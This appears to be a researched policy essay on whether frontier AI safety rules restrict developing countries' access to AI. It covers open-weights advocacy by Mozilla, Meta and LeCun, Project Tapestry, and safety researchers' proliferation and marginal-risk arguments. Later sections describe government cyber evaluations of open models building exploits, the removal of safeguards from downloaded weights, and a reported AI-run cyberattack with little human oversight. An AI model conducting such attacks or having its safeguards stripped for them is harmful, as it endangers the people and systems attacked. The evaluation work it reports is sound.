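# Do frontier safety rules block developing countries' access to AI? Open-source advocates and their critics

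## The terms of the debate and Mozilla's 2023 Joint Statement

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build them, and the rest of the world uses them largely on those companies' terms. Frontier safety rules are the conditions that lawmakers and developers have set since 2023 on building and releasing these models, for fear that the models could help people carry out cyberattacks, make biological weapons or do other severe harm.

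Open-source advocates object that frontier safety rules could leave poorer countries renting AI from a few foreign companies or going without it. Many safety researchers answer that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that dangerous abilities spread with it. Both sides often use "access" and "openness" without saying which kind they mean.

### Renting a model and holding a copy

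A health ministry in a low-income country that wants an AI assistant for its rural nurses can sign a contract with a foreign company for hosted access. The model runs on the company's servers, and the nurses send questions and receive answers over the internet. The ministry doesn't need powerful computers of its own, but it also has no copy of the model. The company can therefore raise the price, swap in a different version or close the account, and its government may be able to order it to do so.

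A neighbouring ministry downloads a model with open weights instead. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The ministry's engineers install it on computers they control, train it further on national treatment guidelines, and keep patients' records in the country. If the developer goes bankrupt, the ministry's copy still works. But the ministry has to find the hardware, electricity and staff that a hosting company would have supplied.

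Open-source AI, in the strict sense, goes further than open weights because the developer also publishes enough of the model's code and information about its data for outsiders to study the model and rebuild it. Many people use the term loosely for any model they can download. In *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to the US Senate, Mozilla Foundation president Surman (2023) called openness a spectrum. US officials spoke of "gradients" from fully closed to fully open, and SIIA (2024), a software trade association, adopted that description in its advice to them.

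According to Mittal (2026), in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, India's government restricted the hosted service of the Chinese developer DeepSeek because users' data would sit on Chinese servers, but its policymakers privately regarded DeepSeek's downloadable models as a technical asset.

"Access", then, can mean using a model, adapting it, or keeping it after the supplier withdraws it. Hosted access lets people use a model, sometimes a better one than any they can download. Some companies also let customers adapt a hosted model, but the adapted version stays on the company's servers. Only a copy lets the ministry keep the model. If the ministry runs that copy on a foreign provider's machines, however, an export control could still cut off its access to them. Mittal heard speakers in New Delhi warn about this dependence. A copy also does not improve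 by itself, and the developer may never publish the next version.

The licence matters as well. In February 2026 the Indian company Sarvam AI, which has government funding, launched two small language models amid talk of open source. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026), from a British body that promotes open technology, pointed out that the licence required written permission for any commercial use, so it met neither the open-source nor the open-weights standard. Sarvam later released two models under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

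### Four kinds of measure

People use "safety rules" for at least four different things:

- Legal duties on developers oblige a company to do such things as test a model, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents.
- A developer's own release policy settles whether it publishes a model's weights, offers hosted access, or gives the model only to approved users, which is a gated release.
- Export controls are government restrictions on supplying a technology to foreigners, usually on national security grounds, and they can cover chips, weights or hosted services.
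- Proposed bans on releasing weights would forbid developers to publish models above some level of capability or computing power.

These would affect the two ministries differently. An export control on hosted services could, within a day, cut off the ministry that rents access. A ban on releasing weights would not affect that ministry, but it would deny the other the next model, though not the file it already holds. A duty to test or report falls on the developer and would affect the ministries only if the developer responded by withholding a model. A lack of computing power is not a rule, but it can also leave a ministry without a model it can run.

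### The Joint Statement

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government hosted about 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Seven companies, including Meta, had published safety policies days earlier. Participants discussed possible rules such as licensing and requiring developers to prove a model safe before deploying it.

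Open source also came up, mostly as a problem. At a roundtable chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, participants granted that open models help transparency and research, but concluded that it is "impossible to withdraw" an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that Yi, who had learned computer science on free software such as Linux, wondered whether that way of working could continue for large AI models.

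In the same week Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an open letter in reply to this mood. The signatories of Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called for "openness, transparency, and broad access" and wanted investment in a range of open approaches, with three aims:

1. to speed up understanding of what AI can do and what harm it may cause, through independent research and shared knowledge;
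2. to increase public scrutiny, by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems;
3. to lower the barriers to entry for new players who want to build AI responsibly.

The Joint Statement acknowledges that open models carry risks, since malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. It argues that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny tend to make technology safer. It therefore calls the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst." It adds that governments that rush into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition.

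The comparison with proprietary technology is fair but incomplete, because it leaves out what worried Yi's roundtable. A company that hosts a model can block an abusive user or fix a fault for everyone, but it can do neither for copies on other people's machines. The signatories may have thought the gain from scrutiny outweighed this loss of control, but they did not say so.

The statement has 1,821 signatures, according to its page. Yann LeCun of Meta signed, as did Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Meta and Mistral were publishing model weights and had a commercial stake in the outcome, while Schneier and the many academics on the list had no such stake. A few prominent signatories came from developing countries: Pelonomi Moiloa, who runs Lelapa AI, a South African company that works on African languages;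 Sharad Sharma, who co-founded the Indian software think tank iSPIRT; and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

Their presence is the closest the letter comes to the subject of poorer countries. The text never uses the terms "developing countries" or "Global South". The signatories did want openness to be a global priority, but they valued access chiefly as a route to safety and accountability, and they wanted to lower barriers for new developers. Lower barriers would benefit start-ups in San Francisco as well as Johannesburg. The letter does not include the case for poorer countries that LeCun has made at length elsewhere.

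The signatories also did not ask for every model to be free to download. They wrote that they held "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", and they named no law or bill that they opposed. An advocate who cites the 1,821 names as opposition to a particular safety rule is therefore overstating what the signatories agreed to.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), by contrast, 28 countries (including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria) and the European Union welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity but did not mention open source. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a debate about open-source models and a separate concern that developing countries may have limited access to the technology needed to build AI, but nobody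 seems to have connected the two.

### From competition to countries

Mozilla came to its argument about countries gradually. On 7 November 2023, it published *A Third Way on AI* on its blog, by Mark Surman and Camille François, a researcher at Columbia University. They warned that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. They also complained that a handful of people "in just a few corners of the world" decide who benefits from AI and who may use it. Although this complaint was about geography, the remedies they proposed were competition law, well-designed regulation and open source, and the competitors they had in mind were smaller companies and non-profits.

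Surman was more specific in the Senate submission, dated the next day. He told the senators that regulation was necessary and that open-source developers should not be exempt. He opposed a restrictive licensing regime, under which a few dominant companies would become AI's gatekeepers. He also distinguished minimum standards for responsible release, which he could accept, from rules that would in effect ban open source because of hypothetical harms. By that test, Mozilla objected to bans and to licensing strict enough to act as a ban, but not to most legal duties on developers.

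In early 2024 the US Commerce Department asked for public comment on models with widely available weights, a matter that directly concerned foreigners. One of its senior officials had already said that his staff were discussing controls on large language models. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, gathered nearly 50 signatories for a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. It appears in full as the Open Source Initiative's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The signatories asked officials to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people can already do with closed models and older tools. In weighing the danger of disinformation, for example, officials should ask how much an open model adds to what a propagandist can do with a closed image generator or Photoshop.

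They also argued against broad export controls on weights, writing that these might slow American innovation, hamper safety testing, burden small firms and breach the constitutional protection of speech. All of these harms fall on Americans or on research. Users abroad, whom export controls are meant to exclude, are hardly mentioned, unless they are among the "diverse communities" whose needs big companies may overlook. Mozilla's own submission to the US Commerce Department, as summarised in Mozilla (2024), warned that badly designed policy could endanger US leadership in AI. That argument was sensible for its audience but would be awkward to make to people in Nairobi or Dhaka.

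France and India co-hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chairwoman and a member of the summit's steering committee, reported a major shift. Open source had been "framed as a risk" at Bletchley, she wrote, but the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, were now both recommending it. Donors launched Current AI, a public-interest partnership that started with $400 million and named openness among its principles. OpenUK was less positive about the summit, recalling few mentions of open source, most of them under the heading of "public good".

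The final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) among others, partly supports each account. Its signatories favoured solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", but this is one qualified phrase in a long text. The statement did, however, address both openness and help for developing countries, which the Bletchley Declaration had not done. The United States and the UK declined to sign.

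When Mozilla's leaders went to New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, their case now centred on countries. Surman said the world could keep renting AI from a few big corporations or "take back control" (Mozilla, 2026). The announcement presented open source as a path to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run, adapt and govern the AI it relies on without anyone else's permission. In the terms of the two ministries, Mozilla was now asking governments to value keeping a model as well as using it, and to spend public money on the ability to keep one.

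The target of Mozilla's criticism had changed too. In 2023 Surman and François had warned about rules inspired by fear of catastrophe. In New Delhi the complaint was about companies that decide who gets advanced AI and at what price, and the announcement mentions no safety rule. In June 2026 Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, took the US decision to suspend access to Anthropic's model Mythos as a warning that one state could cut off technology that others use. He hoped that "middle powers" such as Canada, the members of the EU and Japan, which are mostly rich, would lead the response. So Mozilla did not explicitly claim in these texts that safety rules shut out developing countries, and a reader has to infer it from the warnings of 2023 and the talk of dependence in 2026.

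### The New Delhi Declaration

Dozens of sessions in New Delhi dealt with open source, and opinions differed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that capable open biology models could help people create new pathogens; OpenUK replied that OpenAI stood to lose business to open source. Mittal reports that some speakers feared enthusiasm for openness would distract the Global South from its shortages of talent, infrastructure and governance. Others acknowledged that the economics of free software only partly apply to AI, which needs so much expensive equipment. Still, there is demand for open tools. India's competition authority found in a survey that 76 per cent of the country's start-ups built their applications on open-source technologies.

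In the New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the governments agreed in careful terms that open-source AI applications and other accessible approaches, "where appropriate", can help AI systems spread and adapt across sectors. Mittal reads this as support for openness where the context warrants it, which seems right. The declaration had 88 endorsers when the summit adopted it, and the ministry's list has since grown to 92. This time the list includes the United States and the UK, along with China.

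Agreement on that scale was possible partly because the text commits its endorsers to so little. None of them agreed to publish a model or to keep a foreign ministry's account open. The sentence on open source covers applications built on top of models and does not mention weights. The endorsers recognised that all countries need affordable AI resources, and took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is voluntary and non-binding.

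## Meta and Yann LeCun: open weights as poorer countries' way in

The governments in New Delhi let developers decide whether to publish a model. Among Western models, governments most often built on Llama, a family developed by Meta, the owner of Facebook. Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta for 12 years and was its chief AI scientist until early 2026, argued publicly for publishing these models and continued to after he left. He had signed the Joint Statement, but his own argument dealt with poorer countries much more directly than the statement did.

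### LeCun's argument

LeCun made this argument in full in June 2026, in a keynote at UN headquarters in New York that Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He began by saying that most countries lack the money, computing power or trained people to build a leading large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Some can build one, and LeCun called their models good but "not great".

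People will get more and more of their information through AI assistants, on their phones and later on devices such as smart glasses. LeCun told the audience that "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system". If every assistant comes from a handful of American and Chinese companies, those companies' choices will influence what people in Dakar or Hanoi read about their own politics and history. LeCun wants many different assistants for the same reason people want many newspapers. He had said in New Delhi four months earlier that with assistants from only a few companies "we're in big trouble", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026).

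LeCun's solution is open weights, because a country can adapt a model that it could never have trained. In a September 2024 session published as the World Economic Forum's *AI for Global Good* (2024), he said that many countries, particularly in the Global South, had adopted Meta's models and were adjusting them to their own languages and values. One example was an assistant that his former colleague Moustapha Cissé had built with open models in Senegal for people who struggle to get a doctor's appointment. It has to work in Wolof as well as French. Meta was also working with India's government so that future versions of Llama would support at least the country's 22 official languages.

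In autumn 2023 LeCun wrote a long Twitter post criticizing Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had warned about AI's dangers. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He wrote that the three researchers' "fear-mongering" helped corporate lobbyists, and that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were lobbying for rules that suited their own companies. He argued that if governments regulated open-source AI, a few American and Chinese companies would end up in control. "This is what keeps me up at night," he added, as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

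LeCun took the case to the UN Security Council in December 2024. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, he told members that AI might bring "a new period of enlightenment for humanity". He asked governments to collect cultural material and provide supercomputers in several regions, so that many countries could train one free model together. He also asked them to align their regulations with each other so that these did not hinder open models. In 2026, LeCun said the message "didn't go very far".

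LeCun's arguments about cost, bias and adaptation could all be right without safety rules being the obstacle. When the moderator in New Delhi asked for the single biggest barrier to wider access, nobody named a safety rule. LeCun named the lack of top-performing open models. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank pointed to the concentration of digitised data in rich countries. Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, chose access to open models and the skills to use them, reasoning that countries might acquire infrastructure over time. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, cited the work of documenting more than 2,000 African languages.

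### Who builds on open weights

The best count of government projects comes from the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The index lists 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of them language models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez 2026), by one of the index's compilers, reports that 40 of the 50 language model projects disclosed how they built their models: 17 trained from scratch, 19 started from someone else's open weights, and 4 did both.

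Some of those 23 teams used more than one starting model, which gives 36 uses in all. Five families account for nearly all of them:

| Model family | Developer | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (United States) | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral AI (France) | 7 |
| Gemma | Google (United States) | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI (United States) | 3 |

These numbers support LeCun's claim that governments adapt models they did not train, but they are weaker evidence about poor countries. Chavez gives five examples of models built on Llama, from Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile, and only Indonesia is a middle-income country. Qwen's recent growth fits LeCun's view better. Government-backed teams started four new projects on it in 2025, two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates. The Index also counts projects rather than users,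 so a little-used model counts as much as a popular one.

Most of these governments are also opening their own models. Of the 50 language-model projects, 43 have released weights in some form or announced that they will. Three are clearly closed, including one backed by Brazil and one by Vietnam, both middle-income countries.

Private developers are harder to count. Munga (2026) reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models. The evidence is individual cases and figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. People have uploaded more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen there and 83,000 of Google's models. Those uploads come from all over the world, so they show Qwen's overall popularity but not how much of it comes from Africa.

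The most useful case is Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but used Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train and need less computing power to run. They also fit on a phone and can be trained to handle speech as well as text, which helps where fewer people can read. Munga concludes that such developers choose Chinese models for what the models offer rather than because they come from China.

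The 76 per cent figure for Indian start-ups, which Mittal cites, applies less directly to open weights. "Open-source technologies" can include databases and programming tools as well as model weights, and a start-up that relies on open-source software may still rent its language model from OpenAI.

### Danger and the printing press

LeCun told the UN audience that the dangers critics see in open models are "very widely overstated". He added that finding a recipe for a biological weapon is fairly easy, while building the weapon is extremely hard. A system that finds software weaknesses for cyberattacks can also help the software's owner fix them.

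LeCun compared limiting access to AI for security reasons with limiting the printing press in the 15th century out of worry about what people would print, and called this "medieval obscurantism". The comparison is a good argument against strict licensing. An authority that licensed printers to stop sedition also decided who could print a grammar or a medical handbook. An authority that licensed AI models would likewise control harmless uses, and might overlook the needs of Wolof speakers.

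The printing press comparison describes the danger less well, because a press copies what somebody has already written, whereas a model can write a new program and, with the right tools, run it. LeCun told the same audience that language models are smart in only two areas, coding and mathematics. Cyberattacks require coding, so the worry about them is hard to dismiss even on LeCun's modest view of these systems. Defenders can use the same skill, as LeCun says, but they also have to install the fixes before an attack, and a small hospital or ministry may be slow to do so.

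The comparison also has little bearing on duties to test models or report accidents, which do not in themselves limit access. In an interview recorded in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun used a different comparison for safety in general, saying that careful engineering could make AI about as safe as jet airliners. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, pointed out that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI very little. LeCun conceded that designing guardrails to keep AI from doing dangerous things was "not a solved problem".

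LeCun also distrusts the people who warn about AI's dangers. In late 2025 the American developer Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with very little human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open competitors. Anthropic may well gain from such rules, but its account of the attack could still be accurate. Meta had a commercial interest too. If developers everywhere built on Llama, it could become a kind of standard operating system for AI, and Meta could sell services around it.

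### Meta's change of practice

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the company's position in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that open source would give more people around the world access to AI's benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also wrote that Meta could afford to release its models openly because selling access to them was not its business.

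In February 2025 Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*, which set limits on its open releases. If Meta judged that a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, it would class the model as "high risk" and not release it until it had reduced the danger. If it judged the risk "critical", it would stop developing the model. That July, in a letter on what he called personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

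In 2026 Meta withheld the weights of a new model, Muse Spark. Chavez reports that in Meta's internal reviews the model's chemical and biological abilities crossed the company's high-risk threshold before Meta added safeguards. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing." People who download weights can strip out a model's safeguards, which would explain why a company might be willing to host a model but not release its weights.

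Governments in Indonesia and Chile may have to look elsewhere for their next base model, as LeCun feared, but the immediate cause was Meta's decision under a release policy it had written itself. It is unclear whether safety concerns were decisive, since a company that has spent heavily on a model may also have commercial reasons to keep it to itself. Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach to Qwen.

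On 24 July 2026, Meta nonetheless signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open weights. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed it, including Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Mozilla. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. They conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still considered prohibition the wrong response, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

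Meta could sign this letter without contradicting itself, since the signatories defended the freedom to publish weights and did not promise to publish any. But that freedom does little to help a ministry that wants a successor to its copy of Llama if Meta chooses not to publish one. The signatories wrote about American factories, farms and classrooms, and about the risk of driving innovation overseas. They did not mention developing countries, although Mozilla had spent that February in New Delhi urging the world to stop renting its AI.

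### Dependence on the next release

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University in New York, objects that free weights can also create dependence. People who build on them need the supplier's next release, and may also need its chips and cloud services to run it. Muse Spark illustrates the first problem, because Llama was the most common base in the Index when Meta held back its new model. The signatures on the industry letter lend some support to the second. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so they can earn money from a model that users download for free.

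LeCun accepts part of this criticism. In a statement on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), he says that open weights have spread everywhere, but only a few companies decide how to make the models: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

The usual reply is that nobody can take back a downloaded file. Existing copies of Llama, for example, kept working when Meta decided not to publish Muse Spark. Users of open weights can also change supplier, as Sunflower's developer did, although they have to repeat much of their training on the new model.

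The strength of this reply depends on what the model is used for. A health ministry that uses one to explain treatment guidelines to nurses in their own language might keep the same model for years and update only the guidelines. But a bank that kept using an old model to look for weaknesses in its software would soon fall behind attackers with newer ones.

### Project Tapestry

LeCun's answer is for countries to train the next model themselves. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs Project Tapestry for this purpose, and LeCun became its chief science advisor in April 2026. About 30 researchers and institutional partners met in Paris that May to plan it, including people from India, Vietnam and Singapore. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes a cycle that works roughly as follows:

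1. The partners agree on a shared base model.
2. Each partner trains a copy of it further, on its own data and its own computers.
3. The partner sends back the changes in the model's parameters (its weights) and keeps the data at home.
4. A central team reviews the changes and merges them into the base. The simplest method is to take an average: if three partners arrive at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for the same parameter, the merged model gets 0.4.
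5. Every partner receives the improved base, and the cycle starts again.
6. Any partner can adapt the base to its own languages, laws and institutions, and it owns the result.

LeCun expects this to produce a better model than any company's, because countries could contribute material that no company has. Kim told the New Delhi panel that less than 2 per cent of the world's data sets come from sub-Saharan Africa, so there is a gap to fill. But somebody first has to collect and digitise the missing material, which is slow.

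The project's founders had a worry like Sharma's in mind. Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic, who helped organise the workshop, called the governing principle "anti-capture", meaning that a partner should not join and then lose everything because somebody else changed their business model. The founders want both the contracts and the technical design to guarantee this. At first, however, Tapestry will itself depend on an outside supplier. According to the project's technical website, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, one working group is responsible for choosing an existing open-weights model as the first base and planning a move to the consortium's own models.

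On 1 September 2026 the AI Alliance announced its first results. Organisations in India, Australia and the United States had trained shared models across four sites by exchanging weights, and no training data had left its site. When one site lost its connection, the others carried on with the latest update they had.

Other findings were less favourable to poorer partners. Merging half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse, so a partner with a slow or unreliable connection could be at a disadvantage. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first, and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. In a larger consortium, the best-equipped members could likewise move ahead before learning much from the others. The engineers also have to stop the shared model from memorising private data, because keeping records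 inside a country is of limited use if people can extract them from the model. Dean Wampler of IBM acknowledged the memorisation problem in the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*.

The most awkward finding for LeCun was that further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. This was an early test, but it suggests that teaching a model Wolof may well be easier than changing its cultural assumptions. A country that adapts a foreign model could end up with an assistant that speaks the local language but keeps many of the original developer's assumptions. That would strengthen the case for taking part in the original training, as Tapestry's partners intend to do, rather than relying on downloads from Meta or Alibaba.

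The consortium planned to finish training its own small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It would attempt a frontier model in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the partners could find enough computing power, data and money.

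## Safety researchers: released weights also spread dangerous abilities

If Tapestry's partners train a frontier model and publish its weights, anyone will be able to download them, including a clinic in Hanoi and a criminal gang. LeCun thinks critics overstate this danger. Many safety researchers think it grows with each generation of models and that, for some models, it will outweigh the benefit to users like the clinic.

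### The proliferation argument

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was an early account of how open weights could cause proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who did not have them. A developer that publishes weights gives up the control it would have over a hosted model. It can't recall the copies or see how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards or train the model further for harmful work. Safety tests before release are therefore less informative for an open model than for a hosted one, because an attacker may run an altered version that nobody tested.

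Releasing a model's weights also lets others use its abilities for far less than it cost to train. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing to train the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it cost at most 6 cents for a 750-word prompt. Some attacks would need few prompts, since one serious flaw in a power company's software may be enough.

Defenders of open source usually reply that openness has made software safer. Seger and colleagues accept this for ordinary software, because fixes are fairly easy to write, usually work, and reach users through automatic updates. A flaw in an AI model is harder to fix because researchers don't fully understand how models work, and attackers have good reason to keep the unrepaired version. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that publishing more capable models would help attackers more than defenders.

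Seger and colleagues wrote that open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. But they thought some later models should not be open-sourced, "at least not initially", and might become safe to release once society had better defences.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the same problems in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has much wider backing. Governments requested the assessment at Bletchley, more than 100 experts contributed, and countries including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria nominated advisers. The report also makes the case for poorer countries almost as strongly as LeCun does, warning that without open weights, communities in low-resource regions "risk exclusion from AI's benefits". It says these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.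 In *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) likewise expect that open access may remain appropriate for most systems, but they want restrictions on frontier models that exceed defined safety thresholds.

These researchers' position therefore poses little problem for now to a ministry that wants a model to explain treatment guidelines in Wolof. That would change if the best general-purpose models crossed a threshold because of hacking or biology skills that the ministry would never use.

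### What marginal risk asks for

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agree that publication is irreversible and that misuse is hard to monitor. Like the signatories of the 2024 letter to Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, they would judge a release by its marginal risk. Most of the group were academics, but it also included people from Meta, Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative. They set out six steps for anyone who claims that open weights increase a particular risk:

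1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Show what open models add, compared with closed models and older tools.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven published studies and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete study may still be right.

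Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, which open image models had made much easier to create. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use models too. But the low rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

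Marginal risk soon became common ground. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus in favour of it, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Seger all joined the writing group for the second edition. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases add up. If each of five releases raised the risk of a given attack by 5 per cent, officials who compared each model only with the one before might approve all five, and the risk would end up about 28 per cent higher.

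### Do the cyber results of 2026 meet the test?

The British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, days before its weights were due out in July 2026. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best closed models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

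The institutes also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The leading closed models turned an average of 20 flaws into the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker hijack the target, while K3 did so with none.

K3 may help criminals more than those scores imply. The scores suggest that it adds little to what closed models can do, but the institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal who rents a closed model would normally face those safeguards. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

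In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases. Developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. Skilled attackers can study a fix to find the flaw behind it without AI, but the model makes this faster and cheaper.

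These results meet part of the test that Kapoor and colleagues set. They identify a threat and show that people can download some of the ability to carry it out, but they don't show how many more successful attacks there will be. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, and the attacker started with access to the network. Most evaluations also fail to compare models systematically with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

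How much this gap matters depends on who has the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues in effect ask those who fear a release to show what risk it would add, which protects harmless models from being restricted over vague fears. Özcan and colleagues reply that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be dangerous. A company can restrict a hosted model the same day it turns out to be dangerous, but once weights are openly released, new proof of danger comes too late for that model and can only inform decisions about later ones.

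### Removing hacking material before release

A developer can also try to publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company also trained a version with that material left in, which solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81 per cent, and K3 had solved 33.3 per cent.

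The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason they didn't remove more is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to increase. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Filtering may work better against dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen more harmful, because a developer can remove that knowledge without damaging much else.

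Filtering is also meant to make it harder for someone to restore dangerous abilities through further training. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent such retraining 10 times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Moonshot's percentages don't show whether its cuts achieved this, because they apply to the model as released, not after an attacker has tried to retrain it.

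DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. An attacker put off by Moonshot's cuts could download DeepSeek's model instead, while a defender who used Kimi to look for flaws would have a slightly weaker tool. Özcan and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2025, when Anthropic flagged the weapons risk of its closed Claude Opus 4 while DeepSeek published a model with higher general scores. They concluded that voluntary decisions by single companies were not enough and called for common standards.

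### What withholding a model buys

Withholding a model only delays the spread of its abilities, because other developers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Several other major releases had trailed by two to six months.

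Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to approved organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Counting from mid-April, a comparable open model would appear in mid-July if the lag is 93 days, or between mid-June and mid-October if it is two to six months.

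Some of these abilities appeared about when the calculation predicted, and others appeared later. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in July but could not produce the most serious browser exploits. By late October, GLM 5.3 was building exploits for Firefox, using published fixes as a guide. The gated release may therefore have given defenders between three months and more than six, depending on the kind of attack.

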